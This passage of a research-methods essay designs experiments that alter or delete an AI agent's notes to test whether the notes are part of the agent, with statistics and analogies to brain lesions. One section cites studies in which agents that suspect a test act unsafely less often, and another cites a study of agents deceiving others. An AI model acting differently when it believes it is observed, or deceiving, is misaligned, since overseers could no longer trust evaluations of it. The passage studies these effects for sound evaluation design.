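Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, because they always agreed. Comparing final scores would have missed it too, because they never differed. A researcher should therefore let some original runs continue and compare them step by step with restored copies. If the model runs on a company's servers, exact replay may be impossible, and the researcher then has to compare averages over many runs.

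### Versions of the notes

At the fork, the researcher gives each copy one of five versions of the notes:

| Condition | What the researcher does | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Leaves the notes alone | (Baseline) |
| Sham | Rewords the notes without changing any fact | Compared with intact: that restarting or editing alone changed the result |
| Blank | Deletes the text but keeps the file | Compared with removed: that only the missing file mattered |
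| Mismatched | Puts in equally long notes from another list | Compared with sham: that any notes of this kind would help as much |
| Removed | Deletes the file | Compared with intact: that the agent can do as well with no file |

*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, uses a similar sham control. It repeats the agent's own action through the same process of restoring and continuing a run, five times each. This controls for the effects of restarting, chance, and the agent's ability to recover unaided.

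Another group of runs tests whether the agent accepts claims without checking them. As in the earlier method, the same false date appears either in the notes or on a web page, and the agent has a way to check it. The wording should be identical in both places, because models respond to where a claim seems to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same wrong claims either as the model's own reasoning or as coming from a user, tool or memory. Changing the apparent source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

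### Timing, dose and restoration

A single fork point could be unusual, so the researcher repeats the test early and late in the job. If losing the notes does harm only after the agent has cleared its context window, the window probably held a second copy until then. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests search agents at every search step, deleting each of ten search results in turn and rerunning the agent from there.

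The size of the change also matters, so the researcher could alter one, five or all twenty of the dates saved so far. If the agent copies from its notes, errors should appear in the rows with altered dates, whereas a general disturbance would spread errors across the table. Small and large faults may also test different abilities. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of cloud software, distinguishes between a fault that prevents a service from starting and a small defect that lets it run and spread a wrong state. Similarly, an emptied file tests how the agent copes with an obvious loss, while one false date tests whether it checks its notes for errors.

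Detecting a small effect takes many runs. In *HiMPO*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) undid one memory update in each of 250 runs of a question-answering agent and compared the result with a matching restart that kept the update. Undoing the update that their method rated most valuable lowered a score by 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 percent interval 0.003 to 0.057). Undoing a randomly chosen update lowered it by 0.011, and the interval included zero.

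In some runs, the researcher restores the original notes ten steps after changing them. If the success rate then recovers, confusion or wasted steps can't be the main cause of the earlier drop.

### Substitutes, repair and a new task

The researcher varies what is available after the notes go blank, because the interpretation of collapse and repair depends on what else the agent could have done. Some agents get a database with the same dates, some get a backup from which one command restores the file, some get both, and some get neither. This design again uses controlled solvability, but it also requires that the database and the backup be equally easy to use.

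Another group loses both the notes and the database, because removing only one of two interchangeable memories can make it look unimportant, as in the Shapley example. *Methods matter*, a guide to research on brain damage in animals, describes a real case in which two brain structures can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one alone causes only temporary problems, but destroying both causes lasting ones.

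Finally, the researcher changes the task from bridges to tunnels without editing the notes. Notes also differ between runs of the same task, so a control group gets the bridge task in new words. If the notes change much more with the new task than with the new wording, then the agent's activity influences the notes as well as being influenced by them.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Each condition has 200 independent runs.

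| Condition | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 160 | 0.80 |
| Sham | 158 | 0.79 |
| Blank | 110 | 0.55 |
| Mismatched | 100 | 0.50 |
| Mismatched, then restored | 150 | 0.75 |

The content effect is the sham rate minus the mismatched rate, 0.79 − 0.50 = 0.29. The sham condition is a better baseline than the intact one because the researcher edited the notes in both conditions being compared. For two independent groups of n runs with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

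SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

= √[(0.79 × 0.21)/200 + (0.50 × 0.50)/200] ≈ 0.046

The 95 percent interval is 0.29 ± 1.96 × 0.046, or about 0.20 to 0.38. The content of the notes clearly matters.

The sham edit lowered success by 0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.09), so editing may still do some harm. Success was 0.05 lower with mismatched notes than with blank ones (interval −0.05 to 0.15), so we can't tell whether mismatched notes do harm, and such harm could be part of the content effect. Restoring the original notes recovered 0.25 of the 0.29 lost.

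These calculations treat the groups as unrelated. If each sham run and mismatched run instead come from the same fork, the researcher can compare them in pairs, which removes differences in how hard the lists are. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the sham run succeeds, and c the share in which only the mismatched run does. The difference is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √{[b + c − (b − c)²]/n}

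Suppose b is 0.32 and c is 0.03. The difference is still 0.29, but the standard error falls to about 0.036 and the interval narrows to 0.22–0.36. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 313 runs per condition.

The gain depends on how similar the paired runs remain. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the first action a web agent had chosen and reran the agent. The agent's next action was the same in both runs for only 28 percent of pairs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that a single pair of runs can't establish what one action contributed. Running several continuations from each fork helps, but they aren't independent, so the researcher should average them within each fork before calculating the standard error.

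### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view predicts if the notes file is part of the agent. "Open" means the view is compatible with either result. Bold marks the cells where the views differ.

| Response | Causal dependence | Access and trust | Influence in both directions | Self-maintenance | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse when the notes go blank | **Yes** | Open | Open | Open | Open |
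| Compensation with no fall in success | **No** | Open | Open | **Only with repair** | Open |
| Substitution with no fall in success | **Only if losing both does harm** | Open | Open | **Only with repair** | Open |
| Repair when switching is as easy | Open | Open | Open | **Yes** | Open |
| Unchecked acceptance of a false date | **Yes** | **Yes, more than from a web page** | Open | Open | Open |
| New notes when the task changes | Open | Open | **Yes** | Open | Open |

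The view that requires influence in both directions also predicts that changing the notes will change the agent's behaviour, but any of the first five responses could fit that prediction. The view makes a distinctive prediction only when the task changes. The view based on smooth use adds the prediction that the agent's attention will shift, as described earlier, in this case from the bridges to the failing notes.

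Suppose the agent in the worked example checks every saved date against the web, never uses the backup, and writes new notes when the task changes. Its notes would count as part of the agent on the dependence view and on the view that requires influence in both directions, but not on the views based on trust or self-maintenance. Suppose another agent accepts every saved date, restores the file at once, and loses only two points of success. Its notes would count as part of that agent on the trust and self-maintenance views, but hardly at all on the dependence view.

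### Agents that recognise a test

These predictions assume that the agent responds to the loss, but it may instead respond to signs that it is being tested. Yan and colleagues avoided labels such as "corrupted evidence" because a trained agent might recognise them and refuse to summarise the passage. Instead, they generated passages that matched the originals in style and approximate length but changed a key fact. Slonina and colleagues note a similar problem in animal experiments. When researchers use cooling or laser light to switch off part of an animal's brain, the animal may feel the cooling or see the light and change its strategy on those trials.

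Agents sometimes suspect that the whole task is a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found suspicion in the models' visible reasoning in 19 percent of hazardous tasks with a single exchange and 6 percent of those in which the model kept acting and seeing the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39 percent where it did not. By contrast, *Trilemma* (2026), a study of honesty in agents, found that suspicion made no difference to whether agents deceived others. In another 11 percent of cases, agents noticed only that their surroundings were simulated, mostly because the clock moved forward with every tool call.

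A researcher can remove cues that reveal the test and report how often agents voice suspicion in each condition. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that agents may suspect a test without writing it down, so this count may be too low by an unknown amount. Discarding the runs in which agents voice suspicion would be a mistake, because the perturbation may have caused the suspicion. If so, the remaining runs would not be comparable across conditions.

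### Sudden loss and loss with retraining

An agent may cope badly when it suddenly loses a tool or memory, but well once it has practiced without it. Martin and colleagues never took the visible path away from agents trained with one, so their comparison measured how well an agent can learn to manage without a visible path. Deleting the bridge agent's notes in the middle of a job instead measures how well it copes with a sudden loss.

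Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tested both kinds of loss in the same mice. They used light to silence the main visual area of the brain in mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. Silencing it on a third of trials made the mice much worse at detecting them. When the researchers then silenced it throughout every session for six days, the mice recovered most of their ability on the first full day. The deficit returned when silencing went back to a third of trials. The light had no effect on control mice without the light-sensitive protein.

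Quintana and colleagues conclude that the mice normally rely on this area but can switch to others. They distinguish an area that supplies information for the task from one that only supplies background activity that another area needs. If this area only supplied background activity, they argue, the other area would have adjusted during the long silencing, and the final stage would have done little harm. The distinction is similar to that between the bridge agent's notes and its power supply. But the silencing reduced activity by only about three-quarters, so the mice may partly have learned to use what remained.

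A researcher could copy this design by blanking the notes in a third of jobs, then in every job for a while, then in a third again. The agent would need a way to learn between jobs, such as retraining or a second memory store. Otherwise, each loss would be as sudden as the first. If the agent recovered in the middle stage, the notes would be less important on the dependence view. But if it failed again in the last stage, it would still be using its notes first despite having learned another method, which fits the condition of constant use.

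### What an accepted fault proves

He and colleagues question the common assumption that an agent which uses false information in a fault experiment has ignored evidence against it. In one of their tests, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101, the agent never saw any evidence against the report, and in another 27 it saw the evidence only after using the report. The agent relied on the report after seeing evidence against it in only the remaining 17.

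For the bridge agent, the researcher therefore has to record both whether the agent had a way to check the date and whether it saw the correct date before it used the false one. A small cue can affect whether the evidence arrives in time. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which it did fell from 54 to 0 out of 115.

They also recommend scoring prevention, revision and repair separately. Of the 17 agents that saw the evidence in time but relied on the report anyway, 14 still endorsed it at the end. Of the 27 that saw the evidence late, 26 had stopped endorsing it by the end. But an agent that changes its mind hasn't necessarily corrected the booking. Similarly, the bridge agent might fix a date in its table but leave the false one in its notes, which would be revision without repair. People should check these labels, because the best automatic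 method found the exact step where reliance began in only 51 percent of cases.

### Disagreements that no result could settle

Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't settle every disagreement. As Baumgartner and Wilutzky pointed out, experiments can rule out a component but can't establish one. Ruling out the notes file also wouldn't refute extended cognition, since that hypothesis claims only that at least one cognitive process extends beyond the brain.

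Appealing to the best explanation may not separate the views. Murphy's *Pluralist Explanationism and the Extended Mind* describes an argument by Mark Sprevak that extended and embedded cognition explain things about equally well. If Sprevak is right, the sceptics' column in the table will stay open whatever the agent does.

People who hold the other views can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what makes something part of an agent. An experiment that shows an agent trusts its notes but never repairs them can't settle whether trust or repair is what makes the notes a part. It also can't show whether the harness belongs to the agent, which the researcher has to decide before scoring any repair.
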